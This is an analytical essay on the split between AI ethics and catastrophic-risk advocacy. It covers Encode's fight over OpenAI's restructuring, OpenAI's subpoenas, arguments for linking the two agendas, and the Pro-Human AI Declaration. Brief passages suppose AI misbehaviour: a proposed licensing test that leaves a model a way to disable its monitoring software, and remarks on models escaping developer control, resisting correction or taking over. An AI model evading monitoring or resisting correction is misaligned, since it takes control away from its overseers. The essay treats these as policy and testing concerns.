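Encode still works on both agendas, but most of its effort has moved to frontier AI, and its ethics work has narrowed to deepfakes and children's safety. These subjects have bipartisan support, which police surveillance and racial bias often lack. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that when a partner asks Encode to support a child-safety bill, Calvin examines how it would affect free speech, and that the group keeps firm limits on what it will back. Encode therefore spends staff time on these bills, though often because an ally has asked for its support.

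### The fight over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to ensure that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, which capped investors' returns. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to have a *public benefit corporation* run the business. The directors of such a company must balance a public purpose against shareholders' financial interests.

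Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owned a competing AI company, was already suing to stop the change. On December 27 Encode filed an amicus brief supporting his request for an injunction on that one point. Judges who consider an injunction may weigh the public interest, and Encode tried to show that the public had a great deal at stake:

- OpenAI's directors had a legal duty to its charitable mission. Directors of the new company would owe no duty to the public under Delaware law.
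- OpenAI had promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A company that had to seek returns for its investors might be unable to keep that promise.
- The nonprofit's board could cancel all investors' equity if safety required it, and would lose this power.
- Control over AGI was itself a charitable asset, and no price could compensate the nonprofit for giving it up.

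Encode's brief drew on both AI ethics and catastrophic risk. It quoted the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed. It then argued that a judge could see the public interest without believing in extinction risk, because bias, disinformation and lost jobs were already problems. This second argument was less closely connected to the remedy, since nonprofit control had not prevented those harms.

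The court accepted the brief, but in March 2025 the judge refused the injunction and scheduled an early trial. Encode then turned to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities and could block the deal. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Gandhi and Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had signed Encode's brief, were two of three main authors of an open letter to them that April. Writing under the name Not For Private Gain, they asked the officials to stop the restructuring and, if necessary, replace OpenAI's directors.

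The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who are among the best-known scientists warning of catastrophe. Fortune reported that Margaret Mitchell also signed. Two years earlier, she had attacked the Future of Life Institute's pause letter for ignoring active harms. She could sign this letter without agreeing with Hinton and Russell about extinction, because it was about whether a company should keep its promises to the public. Hinton said he was happy that the letter had nothing to do with Musk.

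OpenAI gave up part of its plan in May and completed a different restructuring on October 28, 2025, after accepting 20 conditions from the attorneys general. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compared the result with the original proposal:

| Issue | OpenAI's proposal, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
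| Nonprofit's control | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Can appoint directors and halt a model's release |
| Promise to help a safer competitor | Dropped by default | Kept as a principle, but outside the company's binding certificate |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About $30 billion, according to press reports | About $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the company grows tenfold |

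The campaigners called this a substantial improvement but still thought it contradicted OpenAI's charitable mission. Almost the same people sit on the nonprofit's board and the company's board, so the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove directors may mean little in practice. The promise of extra shares also rewards the nonprofit for rapid growth, which might influence its judgment about whether to release a model. The rise in the nonprofit's stake from $30 billion to $130 billion partly reflects OpenAI's higher value. As a share of the company, it went from between 9 and 19 percent to 26 percent.

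Encode claims to have "improved the outcome". This is plausible, but its influence can't be isolated because Musk was suing at the same time and more than 50 leaders of California nonprofits had separately petitioned the state.

### The subpoenas

In August 2025, while Encode was fighting over OpenAI's restructuring and SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home at dinnertime with a subpoena from OpenAI. Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that there were two subpoenas, one for Encode and one for Calvin personally. Calvin waited until the governor had signed SB 53 before telling the full story on X on October 10. He accused OpenAI of using its case against Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics.

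Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded by publishing the list of requests, which the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduced in full. There were nine:

1. Documents on any role Musk had in founding Encode.
2. Documents on coordination with Musk, the Future of Life Institute, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg in Encode's work on OpenAI or the lawsuit.
3. Communications with the same people and organizations about OpenAI or the lawsuit.
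4. Documents on any money from Musk.
5. The names of all Encode's funders, with amounts and dates.
6. All documents about OpenAI's governance or changes to it.
7. All documents about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI.
8. Documents on any involvement by Musk in an open letter to OpenAI.
9. Documents on a February 2025 bid to buy OpenAI, or any similar offer.

Kwon said Encode had quickly sided with Musk without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He called subpoenas a routine step when an outside group enters a lawsuit. He wrote that the word "all" was standard language that lawyers expect to narrow through negotiation. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, and that the law firm's process server had phoned Calvin in advance to arrange the visit.

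This explains some of the requests. OpenAI had accused Musk of harassment in its own claims against him, so it had a reason to ask whether he was paying its critics. Encode also takes money from the Future of Life Institute, which once counted Musk's foundation as a major donor. That link is indirect, and nothing suggests that Musk had any say in Encode's work. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and that its staff had never spoken to him.

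Kwon's account explains the sixth and seventh requests much less well, since they covered documents about OpenAI's governance and SB 53 whether or not they involved Musk. Calvin would have had to hand over his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, a whistleblower bill still before the legislature. Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who had worked on the Not For Private Gain letter, pointed out in posts quoted by thezvi that filing an amicus brief does not make a group a party to the case. Encode had also stated in the brief that only Encode and its lawyers had paid for it.

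Encode was one of at least seven nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Page noted that three of the others had filed no brief in Musk's case but had campaigned against the restructuring. One of the three was the Midas Project, whose founder, Tyler Johnston, wrote in his own thread that OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of everyone his group had spoken to about the restructuring, as Goldman quoted.

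The pattern fits Calvin's charge better than it fits a narrow search for Musk's money, but it does not prove what OpenAI's leaders intended. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested they might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, though he did not think that was any better. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

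Encode objected to the subpoena and handed over nothing. According to Calvin, OpenAI never replied. Even unenforced, the subpoena could still be a serious burden for an organization with three full-time employees. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that during the last negotiations over SB 53, the staff had to worry about their texts and about leaks of their conversations with legislators.

### A conciliatory reply, and relations since

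Encode was polite to OpenAI throughout. When the first reports of subpoenas appeared, The Decoder quoted Revanur as saying, "Fundamentally, we respect OpenAI and want its mission to succeed." Calvin praised the company's safety research in the same thread where he accused it of intimidation. Encode later went further in a statement on X, saying that OpenAI's concerns about collusion had been reasonable, that the company's success was critical to American dominance, and that people criticized it disproportionately.

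The 80,000 Hours interviewer asked Revanur about these lines in 2026 and suggested they read like appeasement from a badly shaken group. Revanur answered that the statement had also said OpenAI's conduct fell well below the standard it should meet. But she wanted to be able to work with the company later, because Encode would meet its lobbyists in every state where Encode supported a bill. She said relations had since improved quite a bit, helped by OpenAI employees who had sympathized with Encode.

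Revanur sees OpenAI's support for Illinois's SB 315 as partial vindication of Encode's diplomacy. The law requires outside audits, which the company had opposed in California the year before. But she also credits employees who had begun to notice the company's lobbying, and a growing realization inside OpenAI that fighting every regulation was not working. Those pressures might have changed its position even if Encode had stayed angry.

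Other groups have made the opposite choice. Public Citizen and its allies, for example, sued OpenAI and four other companies in November 2026. Encode's approach gives it a better chance of negotiating a bill's text with the companies the bill would regulate, but it also gives people who distrust those companies reason to wonder how hard Encode will push them.

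## Arguments that the two agendas belong together

Some researchers argued for linking the two agendas years before the quarrel of 2023. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) called it a mistake to treat short-term issues such as privacy as disconnected from long-term ones such as superhuman AI. Advocates now use at least five arguments for linking the agendas. They often don't distinguish between them, but the arguments have different weaknesses, and someone can accept one without accepting the rest.

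### Attention is not a fixed sum

In October 2023, eight members of Congress involved in AI policy received a joint letter, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023). The two groups described bias, disinformation and lost jobs as problems that had already arrived, and loss of control as one that might follow. They called the choice between the two a false one:

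1. Attention to future catastrophe hurts work on present harms only if the amount of attention is fixed.
2. It is not fixed. Congress can deal with both in one law, and people who worry about one danger from AI may become more alert to others.
3. So nobody has to choose between the agendas.

The letter included no evidence that attention can grow in this way. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only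 in content. Everyone then rated statements about what AI might do. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed those ratings.

| What people rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28, significant | Not reported | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause present harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18, significant | Not reported | +0.12 |
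| Likelihood of present harm, 1 to 10 | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harm, 1 to 10 | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

"Significant" here means statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will appear significant by chance.

Only one result looks like distraction, the fall of 0.42 in Study 2. It narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against the usual cutoff of 0.05. In Study 3, which was larger, the same rating rose slightly. Study 3 differed in having no British participants and asking each person to rate more statements, so a small effect is still possible. But if catastrophe headlines seriously reduced people's concern about bias or lost jobs, the studies should have shown it more consistently. Participants also still rated present harms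 as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, overstates the study by treating it as proof that the distraction argument is false. The participants read a few headlines once and answered in the same session, which is very different from living through three years of news about extinction. The main results also come from separate ratings, so participants could raise every rating without making the trade-offs that a foundation with a fixed budget faces.

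A later experiment, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), tested which messages move people to act. Among its 1,063 participants, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and those about extinction had the least in every demographic group. This result was unwelcome to the researchers, who take extinction risk seriously themselves. They also noticed that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters of 2023 and rose only in late August 2025, when the press was reporting on suicides linked to chatbots. The timing is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a present harm can draw attention to AI law in general, including laws about catastrophe.

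### Grants and legislators' time

The more serious version of the distraction argument is about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention are diverted.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that long-term risk gets far too large a share of all of these. They write for AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions. They point to the $336 million that Coefficient Giving had put into AI safety research, and to a fellowship through which it placed someone with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of the four senators who led the Senate's AI forums, and was among the eight recipients of the joint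 letter.

This is good evidence of influence but weaker evidence of distraction, which requires that the money or time would otherwise have gone to present harms. A donor who gave up on AI safety might well have funded pandemic preparedness instead of a study of hiring software. Funding for the ethics side also continued. A week after the joint letter, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest.

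Swoboda and colleagues examined the four effects that the distraction argument attributes to talk of extinction, and found little support for any of them:

- **Hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it made investors excited and other people worried.
- **Executives dominating policy debates.** Executives were already powerful, and those in tobacco and energy usually played down the risks of their products.
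- **Companies steering discussion toward the future.** Companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands. Google, for example, switched off an image generator that produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures.
- **Politicians writing laws about future systems.** In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

Most of this evidence consists of examples. A governor who signs several deepfake bills might have signed a stronger one if his staff had not spent the summer on frontier models. Nobody has measured this kind of effect, and measuring it would be hard. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some distraction, but not much.

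The argument is weakest when applied to the organizations that make it. Encode had few employees, so the hours they spent on SB 53 left fewer for police surveillance, however much public concern about AI was growing.

### A common cause

Another argument starts from the companies:

1. A few companies decide which powerful AI systems to build and release, and outsiders have little control over them.
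2. Competition pushes these companies to release systems too early and to lobby against rules. This causes harm now and could cause a catastrophe when the systems are more capable.
3. So people who want to prevent either kind of harm have the same opponent.

Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* makes this case from inside the AI safety community. The newsletter counted 30 lobbyists working on AI for Meta alone. Two thirds of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023 were with industry. Transformer also pointed out that Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, was using the distraction argument. He wanted less talk of "speculative future risks" and more about problems such as labeling AI-generated content. Critics usually accuse companies of using extinction risk to draw attention away from present harms, but companies can do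 the reverse just as easily.

Brauner and Chan add a technical cause in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, which they wrote for TIME to answer the charge that the 2023 statement on extinction was a distraction. Both had helped collect signatures for the statement. Besides competition and weak accountability, they blame the fact that nobody knows how to make an AI system reliably do what its designers intend. Their example is a program meant to direct care to the sickest patients. It used past spending as a measure of need, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it underestimated how sick they were. A future system with a badly chosen goal would make the same kind of mistake with far more power.

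The hospital case does resemble loss of control, but only in part. People chose spending as the measure, and once researchers spotted the problem, a better measure largely fixed it. The program did nothing to prevent the fix. Loss of control is frightening because a system might resist correction, and the hospital case offers no evidence about whether one would.

Blaming a few companies for both problems also fails to explain some present harms. COMPAS came from a specialist vendor, and judges and county officials decided to use it. In Brauner and Chan's main example of present harm, the Dutch tax authority used AI risk profiles to accuse families of fraud and pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty. None of the companies racing to build frontier models caused either harm. An advocate could widen the cause to "powerful institutions that answer to nobody", but such institutions cause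 many other political problems, so this gives no special reason to address these two together.

Even people who agree about the companies may not want to work together. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* treats the unaccountable power of companies like OpenAI as the central question about AI, and in the same passage criticizes a misplaced focus on "hypothetical worlds". Such people may also want opposite remedies. Someone who fears concentrated power may want more competitors and freely available models, while someone who fears loss of control may prefer a few closely watched laboratories to many.

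The common-cause argument works better for newer harms. Adam Raine's parents are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, and OpenAI also builds frontier models. The same managers, under the same commercial pressure, make the decisions that worry both camps. This may be one reason groups that come to work on both agendas put much of their ethics work into chatbots and deepfakes and little into bail algorithms.

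### A common remedy

Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute had a particular law in mind. They wanted the federal government to license AI, much as Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had proposed. They reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Outsiders can't judge a model's dangers unless independent examiners test it.
2. Examiners who have access to a model can test it for discrimination as well as loss of control.
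3. So one licensing system can protect people from both.

Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute proposed that a regulator license both general-purpose models and narrower systems with high-risk uses, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would check for bias and manipulation, and also for loss of control and help with making weapons. The regulator could not approve an advanced system until the developer had shown that the system was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its benefits outweighed its risks.

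Suppose a company applies for a license for a model that employers might use to sort job applications. Examiners could look for discrimination by submitting thousands of identical résumés under names common in different ethnic groups and comparing the scores. They could look for loss of control by giving the model a long task on a simulated network, leaving it a way to switch off its monitoring software, and seeing what it does. Both tests need access to the model before release, examiners independent of the company, and an agency that can refuse the license. Outside auditors have already found bias in facial recognition, and Brauner and Chan think such audits could one day also catch a system evading human control.

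Deciding what counts as passing is harder. The résumé test depends heavily on the employer, who chooses the job, the pool of applicants and the score that earns an interview. The examiners would have to guess at all three. They would also have to pick a definition of fairness, which was the problem with COMPAS. The monitoring test depends more on the model itself, but testing when a developer applies for a license to release the model may be too late, because the model could escape the developer's control during internal testing.

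The letter's comparison shows that the agency's design was unsettled. The two groups wanted an agency like the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets standards, investigates defects and can order recalls, but doesn't license cars before sale. Carmakers certify their own vehicles. The groups described something closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve an airliner's design before it carries passengers.

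Any such law also has to say which systems it covers. A rule based on capability covers every model above some level of ability or computing power, whatever people use it for, while a rule based on use covers every system that does a certain job, however simple the software. A capability rule would not cover COMPAS, which was far too simple, and most rules about use would not cover a very powerful model that a laboratory kept for its own research. A law that serves both agendas therefore needs both kinds of rule, and the letter included both.

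The European Union's AI Act shows that one law can cover both agendas. It regulates high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and it has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties that normally begin once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. But the Act looks more like two regimes than a single license, because the two parts have different requirements and mostly different enforcers. A central AI Office supervises the general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most of the high-risk uses.

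Critics of licensing also worry that it favors companies already large enough to comply. Scott (2026), a commentator at ScheerPost, makes this objection to a more recent proposal for government-backed management of frontier AI, arguing that the proposal could make the leading companies indispensable to writing their own rules. The joint letter had tried to prevent this by asking Congress to give civil society, academics and the public a larger role and by reserving the toughest scrutiny for the strongest models. But a small firm that made hiring software would still have needed a license, and it would have had far fewer lawyers than Google to help it comply.

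### From present harms to collapse

Brauner and Chan argue that the causes of today's harms will do more damage as AI improves. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh goes further and argues that the harms themselves could add up to a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes *decisive* risk, a sudden disaster such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from *accumulative* risk, which builds up through many smaller disruptions. The second idea gives campaigners this argument:

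1. AI systems cause harms that weaken economies, governments and public trust.
2. These depend on one another, so damage to one spreads and makes damage to the others worse.
3. After enough damage, a shock that society would once have survived causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.
4. So reducing some present harms also reduces existential risk.

Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much. She illustrates the idea with a "perfect storm" in an imagined 2040, when deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Because nobody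 trusts official information, governments can't restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic only partly supports her argument, which depends on a collapse being permanent. The shock spread quickly, but the world economy recovered. The second objection is that nobody could predict how so many small harms would interact. She answers that a realistic model has to be complicated, and that regulators could watch for warning signs. She leaves it to later research to determine where the danger thresholds lie.

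The scenario also owes much of its persuasiveness to dangers that already belong to the catastrophic-risk agenda. In her version of 2040, small private laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens, and hijacked devices act as autonomous agents against critical infrastructure. Without these, it is less clear that lost jobs and deepfakes would be enough to cause a catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) had earlier proposed a more modest version, in which present AI systems affect how likely we are to suffer a disaster from an already recognized source, such as nuclear war, without having to cause it themselves.

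People on the ethics side make this argument too. Loi and colleagues describe how human rights violations could weaken democracy, leading to a failure to cooperate and then to an inability to deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as a misaligned AI, and they accuse longtermists of neglecting it because it is harder to model. They acknowledge that this charge of bias needs empirical research.

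But they are wary of any agreement in which present harms matter only because of what they might lead to. If the aim is to prevent extinction, a wrongly jailed defendant counts only as far as the case makes collapse more likely, which is hardly at all. Most people in AI ethics think the defendant counts anyway. Kasirzadeh herself says that not every social harm has existential implications. Her argument gives a catastrophic-risk group a reason to work on propaganda or mass surveillance, and perhaps on unemployment, but much less reason to work on a biased bail score.

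A skeptic can also argue that if work on present harms already prevents catastrophe, there is no reason to fund a separate catastrophic-risk agenda. Swoboda and colleagues consider a similar claim, that existential risk depends on human failings we already have good reasons to correct. They reply that someone has to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most, and that humanity may get only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligent system. That is a fair answer for decisive risk, which work on present harms might miss entirely.

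Accumulative risk also makes it harder to argue for a common remedy. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risk should be managed through central control of advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, and accumulative risk through many separate bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do. She would combine the two approaches in a two-tier framework, which again looks more like the European law than the single license in the 2023 letter.

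### Agreement without shared reasons

All of these arguments try to persuade one camp that it has misunderstood its own interests. The last one doesn't ask anyone to change their mind:

1. People can support the same law for different reasons.
2. Once it passes, the law has the same effects whatever their reasons were.
3. So the two camps can act together without settling their quarrel.

In 1995, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term *incompletely theorized agreement* for cases where people agree on what to do without settling the deeper reasons. Judges may agree on who should win a case without sharing a theory of law, and people may agree to protect an endangered species while disagreeing about why it matters. In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy, proposing that researchers focused on near-term concerns and those focused on long-term ones cooperate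 on selected policies while keeping their separate outlooks.

Working on both agendas suits a field in which even experts disagree about priorities, because advocates who had to agree on a ranking before acting might never start. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a study in which 272 experts chose, from a list of 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that worried them most for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8 percent, followed by concentration of power with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent.

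Bristow and colleagues describe a similar split in values. Catastrophic-risk research tends to be utilitarian and aims to protect as many people as possible, including those not yet born, while AI ethics research prioritizes people who are already badly off. Despite this split, both sides supported the European AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order, according to Transformer. Both sides also supported the letter about OpenAI's restructuring, which Margaret Mitchell and Geoffrey Hinton signed.

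Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also prefer that the two fields work on shared problems rather than adopt a shared worldview, partly because two fields with different outlooks may discover more than one merged field would. But when groups campaign together for a law without settling their disagreements, those disagreements tend to return after it passes, because officials still have to interpret the law and pay to enforce it.

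A hypothetical state bill would create an AI audit office with $10 million a year to "audit AI systems for serious harm". Its two main supporters are a civil rights group that campaigns against biased hiring software and a biosecurity group that worries about engineered pandemics. The groups never discuss what "serious harm" means before the bill passes, because the vague wording lets them both support it.

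The office then works out its costs. An audit of one hiring program costs $200,000, and a full test of whether a frontier model can help make a bioweapon costs $2 million. The civil rights group wants 40 hiring audits, which would cost $8 million. The biosecurity group wants to test four frontier models, which would also cost $8 million. With a budget of $16 million the office could do everything, and the two groups could go on ignoring their differences. With $10 million it can't:

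| Who gets priority | Hiring audits | Bioweapon tests |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights group | 40 | 1 |
| Biosecurity group | 10 | 4 |
| Equal shares of the money | 25 | 2, with $1 million left over |

The biosecurity group won't consider equal shares neutral if it thinks one missed pandemic would outweigh every biased hiring decision in the state. The civil rights group can answer that the biased decisions are certain, unlike the pandemic. The bill's wording had let the two groups avoid this argument.

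The agreement could also break down before the vote. Suppose the makers of hiring software offer to drop their opposition if the legislature removes the hiring audits. The biosecurity group would get everything it wanted, and its partner would get nothing. Both groups had agreed that the whole bill was good, but they could still disagree about whether to accept half of it.

They could protect themselves by writing the funding split into the bill and promising each other to oppose any version that drops either kind of audit. To keep that promise on hiring software audits, the biosecurity group would have to be willing to lose a law it thinks could prevent a pandemic.

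## Bodies that bring both sides together

Two groups can exchange promises like these only if they are already talking. A convening body mainly arranges such talks. It chooses the guests, usually pays for the room, and tries to produce a text that most of them will sign. Each of these jobs gives it some power over the result. It can keep a disagreement out of the discussion by not inviting one side, and whoever drafts the text can word the remaining disagreements so vaguely that nobody objects. Participants may vote on every clause or simply add their names at the end. The text is almost never a contract, so signing it doesn't oblige a group to give the others money, staff time or votes.

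A long list of signatures is therefore weak evidence of critical bridging, because people who sign the same document and then go back to their own work are only coexisting.

### The New Orleans meeting

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute hosted about 90 people at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans who did not know who else would be there. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), published in The Verge, reported that church leaders sat beside union representatives, and progressives who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president sat with supporters of Donald Trump. Nguyen put the meeting in early January, but the institute's event page and its copy of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* both give January 26–28, and the organizers are the better authority on the dates.

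Max Tegmark, one of the institute's founders, had invited the participants who spoke to Nguyen and tried out the idea at an earlier meeting in Manhattan. The group met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. Nobody from the AI industry was invited. Emilia Javorsky, who runs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that this was deliberate. She had watched companies dominate the discussion at other events because of their size and money.

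The institute had learned this partly from its own history. In 2017 it held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced 23 principles for AI research. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed them, including one that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. All three later led companies racing to build more capable systems, and nobody could use the principles to stop them.

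The event page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists people from the many kinds of organization the institute had brought in. They include Adam Billen of Encode, staff from the ACLU and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), two people from the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about loss of control for longer than almost anyone. Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer III killed himself after using a companion chatbot, is also listed. In his biography, Colin McGlynn of the progressive group Demand Progress calls the tension between AI ethics and AI safety counterproductive for both.

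According to the institute's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the text was drafted over several in-person workshops, and the organizers finished it after New Orleans. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped with the draft although she could not attend. Only the institute signed the preamble. The other signatories agreed only "with the spirit" of the principles, so they can reject the wording of any principle without contradicting what they signed.

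Nguyen reported that 94 percent of those present approved of even the least popular position in the text. That figure covers only the positions that made it into the document. At Asilomar, the institute had kept only principles that at least 90 percent of participants supported. If it used a similar filter in New Orleans, the high approval was partly a result of how the positions were selected.

### Thirty-three principles

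The Declaration has 33 principles under five themes: human control of AI, concentrated power, the human experience (childhood, family and relationships), personal liberty, and the accountability of AI companies. Some news reports, including one in Dawn, counted 34, probably because a draft listed the principle on honesty about capabilities twice. The principles divide roughly like this between the two agendas:

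| Agenda | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly ethics | 13 | No exploiting children's emotional attachment; testing chatbots for suicide risk; control over personal data |
| Both | 13 | Human control over delegated decisions; legal liability for developers; independent safety standards |
| Mainly catastrophic risk | 5 | Off-switches; no systems that replicate themselves; no superintelligence for now |
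| Neither | 2 | No legal personhood for AI; AI development should create "authentic value" |

Others might sort a few of these principles differently. The principle that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions" counts here as both AI ethics and catastrophic risk, because it applies to a bail score as well as an autonomous weapon. One principle addresses both by proposing criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for "catastrophic harm".

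More of the principles belong only to the ethics agenda, but the most drastic one belongs to the catastrophic-risk side. It would prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Few legislators of either party would find it hard to support labels on AI-generated content, but a ban that stops the main project of several very rich companies would be harder to support.

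The ethics principles also cover a narrow part of that agenda. Seven of the 13 fall under the theme of human experience, which is mostly about chatbots, children and relationships. Two principles cover privacy, one on personal data and the other on data about people's mental and emotional states. Work gets much less attention. The signatories want AI's benefits to be shared broadly and decisions about how it transforms work to have democratic support, but they propose nothing specific on hiring software, layoffs or the monitoring of employees. The principles address deepfakes only through labeling, which would do little to help someone whose face appears in a sexual image.

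None of the 33 principles mentions discrimination or surveillance, though those on liberty and personal data would restrict some surveillance. A county could keep using COMPAS under this text. A judge makes the final decision, which satisfies the demand for human control, and a defendant with a wrong score might have a right to learn why it was wrong. But the text would not require anyone to check whether the program made more of its mistakes about Black defendants.

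Nobody involved has publicly explained this omission. The most likely reason is that racial discrimination divides the progressives and conservatives the institute wanted to unite, while harm to children does not. The Project Liberty Institute, which works on people's control over their data, attached a note to its endorsement of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, saying that some provisions on liability and competition would need more detail. The note is a small step toward critical bridging, because a signatory put on record what the shared text had left unclear.

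### Who signed and who did not

The institute published the Declaration on March 4, 2026. Encode signed as an organization, and Sneha Revanur signed in her own name. Public Citizen, the Center for Humane Technology, ControlAI and Pause AI also signed. The best-known endorser from AI ethics was Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute.

The AI Now Institute itself was not on the full list in April, and neither were DAIR, the ACLU, EPIC or the digital rights group EFF. The ACLU and EPIC had staff among the New Orleans biographies, so they had probably heard of it, but their absence doesn't prove that they objected. The Heritage Foundation had also sent people and was missing too. So were the Center for AI Safety, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation, although people from all three signed as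 individuals. Employees can usually sign faster than their organizations, which may need approval from lawyers and a board.

The missing ethics groups have their own network. EPIC, MediaJustice and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law all signed a separate joint statement published by the AI Now Institute. The Economic Security Project signed both that statement and the Declaration, so the two networks overlap, but most of the organizations with the longest record on race and policing belong to only one.

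By December the Declaration had 908 individual and 313 organizational endorsements. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, endorsed it, although executives had not been allowed to help write it. The totals are a weak measure of political strength because anyone can apply through the website. The April list included a bus driver, a seventh grader and at least two travel businesses, and several names appeared more than once.

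The signatories' later actions are more informative. Three of the four groups that sued the leading AI companies in November (Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) had endorsed the Declaration, and their demand for a halt to new models goes at least as far as the Declaration's principle on superintelligence. The New Orleans meeting may not have led to this, since only the Alliance appears in the meeting's published biographies and groups that campaign on children's safety have plenty of other chances to meet.

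### The institute's poll

Two weeks before the launch, the institute tested the principles on the public. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports the answers of 1,004 likely voters, whom pollsters surveyed online on February 19 and 20. For the main question, respondents chose between two descriptions of the future:

- **Statement A:** AI serves people instead of replacing them, and they remain in control of it. No small group gains too much power, society shields children and relationships, people have strong privacy rights, and companies answer for the harm they cause.
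- **Statement B:** AI progress moves fast. Governments avoid heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works.

Eighty percent chose A and 10 percent chose B. Eighty-nine percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 chose A, as did 73 percent of those who voted for Trump.

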